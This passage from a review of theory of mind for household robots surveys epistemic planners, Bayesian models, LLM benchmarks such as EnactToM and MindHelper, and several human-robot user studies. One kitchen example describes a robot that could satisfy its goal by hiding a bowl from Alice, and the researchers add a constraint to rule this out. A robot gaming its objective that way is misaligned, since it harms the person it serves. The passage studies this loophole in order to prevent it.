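They recruited 35 people and analysed the results of 30. Each person taught three learners, in varying order. One was the level-2 learner. The other two had no model of the teacher, but they also sometimes made two comments, so that the level-2 learner would not do better simply by giving more information. One of these two did this whenever the level-2 model would have, and the other did it at random times.

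After double comments, participants placed more informative cards for the level-2 learner than for the other two (p < 0.003 in both comparisons). After single comments, the level-2 learner and the one that shared its timing both did better than the one with random timing. Both the content and the timing of the comments therefore mattered. Participants also rated the level-2 learner's comments more useful, with an average of 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others.

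The practical benefit was small. People needed somewhat fewer cards to teach the level-2 learner than the one with the same timing (p < 0.044), but the overall difference between the three learners was not significant at the 5% level. Sessions were no shorter, people were no more confident, and many wrote that they could not tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues think the task was too easy. The experiment also does not compare one level of modelling with two, which is the comparison that would matter most to a robot designer. The teacher always knows the rule, so modelling her beliefs about it adds nothing.

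### Asking a language model

A large language model needs no epistemic state, list of actions or likelihoods. A user can describe what happened in ordinary words and ask where Sally will look for the marble. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the answers. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites one paper that found models performed as well as adult humans on higher-order tasks and another that found they failed after trivial changes to a story. The second paper dates from 2023, and models have improved a lot since.

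A robot also has to use a correct answer about someone's beliefs at the right moment. *EnactToM* distinguishes literal theory of mind (reporting what someone believes when asked) from functional theory of mind (acting on that knowledge without being asked).

### Choosing actions in a simulated home

EnactToM measures both abilities with 300 tasks in a simulated house. A language model controls two to four agents, usually three, which have to move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent has private information, is barred from certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In one task, the only agent that knows which cabinet a picture frame should go in is not allowed to enter the kitchen, where the cabinet is. At the end, each agent also has to answer questions about what another agent knows, with goals nested up to depth three.

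The researchers' program accepted a task only if agents could complete it when everyone had all the private information. Failures should therefore come from problems with coordination rather than with finding or carrying things. The researchers tested seven models in 2026 and ran each task three times. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions correct, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions correct, hard |
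|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

On the hard tasks, every model was much better at answering belief questions than at completing the task. The benchmark's headline result is that no model completed any hard task in all three runs, but this follows almost automatically from the low average success rates. A model that succeeds one time in twenty would pass three independent runs on about one task in 8,000.

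The gap between answering and acting does not appear in every model's results. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models scored higher at completing tasks than at answering questions, and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both. The hard tasks were partly selected for model failure, since their generator learned from examples that GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-v3.2 and a Claude Sonnet model had mostly failed. The benchmark has 150 tasks of each kind, but the percentages and error margins correspond to samples of 40. For the last three models in the table, some runs were missing and counted as failures.

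The most useful part for robot designers is the analysis of 40 failures, 37 of which came from poor handling of who knew what. In seven cases, an agent told a partner something important only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In the picture frame task, the agent who knew the right cabinet spent 15 turns on other work while a second agent guessed a cabinet and told a third to put the frame there. The first agent sent a correction only when the episode was almost over. In eight other cases, an agent did the physical job but didn't make sure that the teammate who needed to know about it knew. For instance, one agent opened a fridge and then sent everyone a message that did not mention it. Four failures involved wasted messages, such as repeated attempts to reach someone the agent was not allowed to contact.

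An epistemic planner handles most of these problems explicitly, since it treats telling someone something as an action with its own effect on the state. EnactToM uses a planner to check its tasks, but the researchers did not offer that planner to the models because it has access to everyone's private information. The results include no planner working from a single agent's point of view, which would be a fairer comparison.

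*MindHelper* tests a different skill, deciding when to step in. A robot watches people in a simulated home and should help only if a false belief or an unstated goal is getting in someone's way. In one episode, David looks for an apple that is now in the refrigerator. The robot should wait until his mistake stops him from finding the apple, then bring it to him.

The 2026 tests covered nine existing models and MindClaw, a system built by the same researchers. The table shows MindClaw and the three existing models with the most notable results.

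| System | Tasks completed | Helped in time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 10.6% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 0% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0% | 12.1% | 94.3% |
| MindClaw | 14.4% | 35.7% | 99.9% |

The typical error was to do nothing. One model, OneThinker, stayed silent in every episode, so it got a perfect score for silence and averaged 50% across the last two columns. GPT-5.4 averaged 55% across the same columns, only slightly better than always staying silent.

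MindClaw keeps one table of where each object is and another of where each person believes it is. A separate component decides at each moment whether to update the tables, reason about the person, act or do nothing. The full system failed about six tasks out of seven, and without the belief table it completed none. MindClaw used half as many tokens per episode as GPT-5.4 because it did not run its reasoning and action modules at every step.

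Neither benchmark gives a human score, so it is hard to know how much of the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves. Both also tested models older than those of autumn 2026. *EmbodiedLab* (October 2026) tested newer ones on a related skill, running experiments to find something out. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of its 35 tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 25.7%. These tasks concern an agent's own ignorance, not other people's beliefs, so they cannot show whether the newer models would do better on EnactToM or MindHelper.

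### Translating a request for a planner

A language model can also write the planning problem and leave the search to a planner. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys about 80 papers on this approach. The approach suits language models because they handle ordinary wording well and were trained on many planning files. Unlike a language model, the planner guarantees that its plan solves the problem as written.

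*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system that does this without human help. One language model turns a request into a PDDL domain and problem. Others correct the syntax, look for contradictions and check requirements such as time limits. An ordinary planner then finds a plan, and a final module translates the plan into everyday language.

The weak point is the language model's translation of the task into formal files. If the model writes the goal of the glasses task as K_h(box1 ∨ box2), which is already true, the planner returns an empty but valid plan. A checker given only the formal files cannot detect that the goal is wrong. According to Tantakoun and colleagues, writing the general rules of a domain is harder than writing a single task, and current methods often require users to spell out every detail. They recommend generating several candidate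 versions and refining them. One system they describe reached nearly 100% accuracy on single tasks in 2024, even with the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo, by translating in stages and passing the result through a logical reasoner.

The case for always handing the search to a planner has weakened. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new planning tasks in PDDL and checked every plan with a validator. In the 2026 version of the results, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best classical planner solved 234 within half an hour per task. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks when all the names were replaced with random strings, so its success did not depend only on familiar words.

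All of these tasks were classical, and none involved beliefs. A program could first compile an epistemic task into a classical one, as Muise and colleagues do, but that can produce thousands of facts. A language model cannot prove that no plan exists, and it needs far more computing power than a planner that runs on a single processor core. The lack of a guarantee matters less when a validator checks each plan, because the robot can reject a bad plan before acting on it.

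### Comparing and combining the approaches

| Approach | Guarantee | Nested beliefs | What someone has to supply | Handling of noise | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic planner | Plans work if the model is right | Any depth in principle | Facts, actions and who notices them | Poor, since one missed event can mislead it | Under a second to hours, and some searches never end |
| Bayesian theory of mind | Probabilities are right if the assumptions are | Usually only beliefs about facts | Possible goals, rewards and how reliably people pursue them | Good | Grows with the number of beliefs and goals to compare |
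| I-POMDP | As above, but usually only approximate | Any fixed level, with level 2 tested on people | The same for each agent and level | Good | Grows extremely fast with the level |
| Language model alone | None | Tested to depth 3, with poor results on hard tasks | A description or images | Copes with loose wording, but often misses when to act | About 16 minutes per EnactToM run |
| Language model and planner | Plans work if the translation is right | Whatever the planner supports | A request, and ideally a check of the translation | As for the planner | Translation plus search |

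An epistemic planner is the best choice when the situation is well defined and mistakes would have serious consequences, because a person can inspect the model and check the plan. It is also the only approach in the table that can prove that a goal is unreachable. But its guarantee is of little use if the robot has misread the scene.

Bayesian theory of mind is more useful when the robot has not seen everything. Hellou and colleagues mention a robot that keeps track of medicines and stops a patient from taking the wrong one. If the patient reaches for the wrong bottle, that movement is evidence of a mistake, even if the robot never saw anyone swap the bottles. I-POMDPs are worth using only if the person's beliefs about the robot affect what the robot should do, as in the card study. Language models are hard to replace when nobody can list the objects, goals and actions in advance, as is usual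 in a home.

Because these approaches have different strengths, researchers have started to combine them. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), a Bayesian model infers a person's goals and beliefs from their actions, and epistemic logic then evaluates sentences about what that person believes. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) reduces the modelling work by having a language model write the PDDL domain that underlies the model of the person. *DEL-ToM* (2025) uses dynamic epistemic logic to generate correct belief updates and trains a checker on them. The checker helps small language models reason more reliably about beliefs.

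In *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models*, Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2026) go further and have a program learn to turn the robot's own belief into an estimate of someone else's. They argue that hand-written logical models break easily when events are unpredictable, and that exact nested probabilities take too long to compute. They tested the program in a small grid world, where a simulated robot had to follow another agent to an unknown destination. The robot learned faster and earned higher rewards with these estimates than when it received the other agent's true current belief without any history. The results are preliminary, and the program assumes that everyone perceives and acts in the same way, which would be a problem with people who are distracted or see poorly.

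A household robot today could sensibly combine a language model that interprets requests, a probabilistic model that estimates what people believe, and a planner or validator that checks the plan before the robot acts. MindClaw completed no tasks without its belief table, which supports keeping explicit beliefs in such a system. But that table, like the belief lists of earlier robots, cannot represent nested beliefs.

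## Testing the robot with people

A robot can be right about what a person believes, carry out its plan correctly and still leave the person worse off. *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Hari and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a kitchen task. Alice wants a bowl that she believes is in cabinet 1, but Bob has moved it to cabinet 2. The robot's goal is to remove any disagreement between itself and Alice about which plans for fetching the bowl would work. It could do this by telling her that the bowl is not in cabinet 1 and then hiding it somewhere else. They would then agree that fetching it from either cabinet would fail, and Alice would have to search the kitchen. Shvo and colleagues ruled out such solutions by also requiring the robot and human to agree on at least one plan that works.

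Researchers have to test separately whether the robot's model matches what the person believes, whether the plan works, and whether the person is better off.

### What to measure

The most direct way to check the robot's model is to ask the person. Kolb and Feigh (2024) did this in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, using a video game in which a person and a robot cook soup together. They paused the game every 30 seconds and asked the player two multiple-choice questions about the kitchen and the task. They compared the player's answers with those that two programs predicted from the robot's estimate of what the player had seen. One program used hand-written rules and the other a language model. Both programs' predictions agreed moderately well with the players' answers, even when the robot could see only part of the kitchen.

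Overall agreement can make a robot look better than it is. Suppose a player's answers match the facts on 90 questions out of 100. A robot that assumes everyone knows everything would agree with her 90 times and miss all ten of her mistakes. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for the questions players get wrong.

If a plan depends on what h thinks r knows, researchers have to ask participants about that too. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) gave 155 people a false-belief task in which they had to work out what a robot had perceived in order to predict its behaviour, and concluded that people find this difficult. A plan may therefore fail if r stays silent because it expects h to realise that r knows the answer. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) measured a similar kind of belief by asking participants whether they or the robot would be better at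 picking up a particular item, then scoring how far each judgement was from the truth.

Task success, time and errors show whether the plan works. For a robot that helps mainly by speaking, researchers also need to count the unnecessary remarks it makes and the necessary ones it omits. They need both counts because a robot can always lower one by raising the other.

Measuring whether the person is better off is harder. Most studies use questionnaires about trust, workload or helpfulness, but a high trust score is not always a good sign. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) found that people who built pyramids with a robot trusted it more when the task put them under high cognitive load. Trusting a robot that is wrong can also do harm, so it is better to measure whether people trust the robot when they should. *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot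 Collaboration* (Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, 2022) compared three robot personas in an online maze task and found that the one that imitated theory of mind made people's trust and decisions more appropriate.

### Robots with and without belief reasoning

Angelopoulos and colleagues ran one of the larger comparisons, an online study with 110 participants. Participants saw where a ball and a teddy bear were in a simulated room. Fog then hid the room, and the toys changed places. Next, each participant met one version of a robot that would tidy the toys away, and chose whether it should start on the left or the right.

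| What the robot considered | What it did |
|---|---|
| Her wishes and beliefs | Went where she asked, told her that someone had moved the toys, and asked which one to pick up |
| Her beliefs only | Told her about the swap and picked up the toy in front of it |
| Her wishes only | Went where she asked and said it was picking up the object she had suggested |
| Neither | Went to the other place and said it was picking up the object |

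Participants rated how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how far it met their expectations. The two robots that mentioned the swap each scored higher on this combined measure of transparency than either of the two that did not. Based on the test statistics, the robot that considered both wishes and beliefs scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the one that considered neither, which is a large effect. Its score did not differ significantly from that of the robot that considered only beliefs.

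The most transparent robot was not the most trusted, contrary to what Angelopoulos and colleagues had expected. Trust differed significantly only between the robot that considered beliefs alone and the one that considered neither, by roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations.

Every participant had a false belief about the toys, so a robot that announced every change would have told them the same thing without modelling anyone's beliefs. The robot that considered neither wishes nor beliefs also disobeyed its instructions. So the results are good evidence that people want to hear about a swap, but not that a robot needs to work out who already knows about it.

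*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviews this study and seven others. All eight collected people's judgements, but none reported how many interactions succeeded or failed, or checked whether the robot's explanations matched its internal reasoning. Only two met the reviewers' threshold of 100 participants. The review also cites Angelopoulos and colleagues as showing that robots that reason about beliefs seem more trustworthy, but their mixed results don't fully support that claim.

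The study by Shvo and colleagues, also in the review, is the closest to epistemic planning. They ran Muise and colleagues' planner on a Pepper robot and showed people recordings of either this robot or a comparison version in three scenarios. In every scenario, viewers rated the planner's robot, which had theory of mind, higher for helpfulness and for recognising, predicting and adapting to what people think (p < 0.001 throughout). The rank statistics correspond to 80 viewers. They imply that, if one viewer were picked at random from each group, there would be a 78% to 86% chance that the one who saw the planner's robot gave the higher helpfulness rating, counting ties as half.

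These viewers were judging a film. Pepper could not pick up a phone charger, so the researchers stopped the camera and put the charger in its hand. They used only simulated people to measure how much the robot helped.

*Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation* (Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange, 2021) measured real people's performance. Fourteen participants made sushi with a robot arm, once with assistance from signals on a screen and once without. They had to remember six recipes and avoid getting in the robot's way. The signals showed the current recipe or highlighted a place that needed attention.

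Participants made 587 errors in 8,515 actions. Buehler and colleagues attributed 481 of these (82%) to things participants did not know or were wrong about, such as which shellfish a recipe needed. With assistance, participants made fewer errors (r = 0.64, p = 0.014) and recovered from false beliefs sooner. Half of them reported high acceptance of the signals.

However, one of the researchers chose when to send the signals, following the same principles as the program. The program needed about eight seconds for each step, while participants acted about every two seconds. When the researchers later ran the program on the recordings, it made a similar decision for 74% of the signals their colleague had sent.

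The experiment compared help with no help, so it could not show whether the help worked because of reasoning about beliefs. To test this, Buehler and colleagues used the unassisted recordings to estimate how three methods would have performed. The first spoke when a false belief was likely to do more harm than an interruption, the second spoke whenever it detected a false or uncertain belief, and the third suggested the next actions after each error. The first could have prevented more errors while interrupting people less. This estimate assumes that people would have understood and used every signal, but some participants had trouble understanding the signals.

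*Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the person can reject the robot's correction. In Manchester, 98 participants watched an experimenter put three coloured balls in boxes, then left to fill in a questionnaire. While they were out, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. Participants then worked with a Pepper robot to reproduce a sequence of colours. The robot tried to correct the false belief of 50 participants and followed the mistaken instructions of the other 48.

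Only eight of the 50 accepted the correction. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot's performance (p = 0.44) or morals (p = 0.75), in how warm or competent they found it, or even in whether they felt it had considered their initial belief (p = 1.0). Some participants said that the correction made them suspicious, or that they trusted the experimenter more than the robot.

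The eight people who accepted gave the robot higher scores for moral trust than the 42 who refused, but they may have trusted it more from the start. The null results don't rule out a modest benefit, because groups of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 standard deviations or more. The paper gives this threshold as 0.25, but detecting a difference that small would take about 250 people in each group.

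*Using Theory of Mind in Explanations for Fostering Transparency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a study with 143 participants in which explanations made a robot seem more transparent, but less so when they took account of what participants already knew. A robot that leaves out what people already know may save them time but seem less open, so transparency ratings are a poor substitute for counting unnecessary remarks.

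### The case against theory of mind in robotics

Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that robotics relies too heavily on inferring hidden mental states. He criticises three assumptions:

- **Inside-out:** meaning starts in a person's hidden mental states and travels outward into behaviour.
- **Mentalizing:** understanding someone requires inference about her mind, rather than interaction with her.
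- **Sufficiency:** behaviour and its context already contain everything that a passive observer needs to interpret them.

Jung's alternative comes partly from conversation analysis, which studies how people make sense of each other turn by turn. For example, whether a hand raised in a hallway counts as a greeting depends on how the other person responds. A robot should therefore learn to enter an interaction, keep it going and repair it when something goes wrong. Each of its actions is also a probe, because the response helps settle what the action meant. Jung credits theory of mind with major advances, but he expects robots built on it to plateau in the range of social situations they can handle.

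A defender of belief modelling can reply that greetings and missing glasses are different problems. The glasses are in box 2 regardless of how anyone responds. If h thinks they are in box 1, she can walk towards it without any sign of trouble between her and r, so r has nothing to repair until she opens the wrong box. This delay matters little with glasses but could matter a great deal with medicine. Probing also requires a model, since r needs some idea of what h might believe to choose a useful question and learn from her answer.

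Some of Jung's evidence is open to the same reply. He cites 2016 work on self-driving cars by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues as a success for modelling social dynamics rather than internal states. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same work as inferring what a human driver wants in order to predict her next action, which they regard as a form of theory of mind. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) also starts from interaction, but it still calls for robots to read and reason about human behaviour.

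The sushi study supports the defender, because most errors came from missing or false beliefs, and information helped people recover. The Manchester study gives Jung more support. The robot correctly identified the false belief, but 42 of 50 people rejected its correction. In a standard epistemic planner, r's announcement gives h the knowledge and achieves the goal, so this plan would have counted as a solution even though it would have failed with those 42 people. When h doubts what r says, r needs to do something more, such as explain how it knows or open the box in front of her.

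A robot can have both a belief model and a way to repair it. In the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe SAMI, a program that introduces online students to one another. SAMI might mistake a student's birthplace for her current home. When she objects, their new design finds the step that caused the mistake, corrects SAMI's record and explains the change to her. A household robot could similarly treat h's "No, they're in box 1" as evidence about what she believes and a reason to check its own record.

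### What a scripted false-belief test leaves out

Passing the Sally-Anne test, as Pepper did in all 25 runs, shows that a robot can keep track of a belief in a story. The experimenter decides when to ask and what to ask about. The robot doesn't have to judge whether Sally needs the marble, interrupt her or persuade her, and nobody measures whether she finds it sooner. A robot could therefore pass every time and still get in people's way in a kitchen. *ToP-ToM* (2023) makes a related criticism, that research had tested whether robots can pass false-belief tests but not how reasoning about false beliefs could improve their decisions.

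Showing a false-belief test to an audience measures what people expect of the robot, which may be more than it can do. In *Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues had 60 people watch a video of a small humanoid robot passing or failing the test, then rate its social intelligence. In an investment game run by Martina Ruocco and colleagues in 2021, people put more money into a robot that had shown better theory of mind on the Sally-Anne test.

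### A minimal study

A better test would give participants a reason to care about both finding a moved object and being interrupted. A participant could proofread a text while fetching objects, such as her glasses, from closed boxes as she needs them. Each participant would work with three robots in random order. One never mentions moved objects, one reports every move it sees, and one speaks only when it estimates that the participant has a false belief that will affect what she does next.

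| What happens before h needs her glasses | Silent robot | Robot that reports every move | Robot that tracks beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves anything | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| A colleague moves the glasses while h watches | Silent | Speaks unnecessarily | Silent |
| A colleague moves the glasses while h is out | Silent, so a remark is missing | Speaks | Speaks |
| A colleague moves an object h does not need while she is out | Silent | Speaks unnecessarily | Silent |

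The second and fourth rows are essential because they are the only ones where tracking beliefs should work better than reporting everything. The robots should work from their own cameras, without a hidden operator, and the experimenter should not repeat actions the robots miss. The robots should all use the same wording and say how they know, for example, "I saw a colleague move your glasses to box 2 while you were out."

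The measures would be:

- **Beliefs:** on a random third of the searches, the experimenter asks h where she thinks the object is just before she looks, and compares her answer with the robot's record. Asking every time might make her more careful than usual.
- **The plan:** the experimenter records whether h opens the right box first, how long she takes, whether she acts on what the robot says, and how many remarks are unnecessary or missing.
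- **Benefit to h:** the experimenter records how much proofreading she completes correctly in the whole session, has her rate her workload after each robot, and lets her choose which robot to keep for a final round.

The main comparison is between the robot that tracks beliefs and the one that reports every move. If participants do equally well with both and have no preference, the simpler robot, which reports every move, is good enough for this task. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two with 80% power would take about 34 participants, and detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 90. A single session may be too short for unnecessary remarks to become irritating, so a robot meant for a home or hospital would also need a trial of several weeks.
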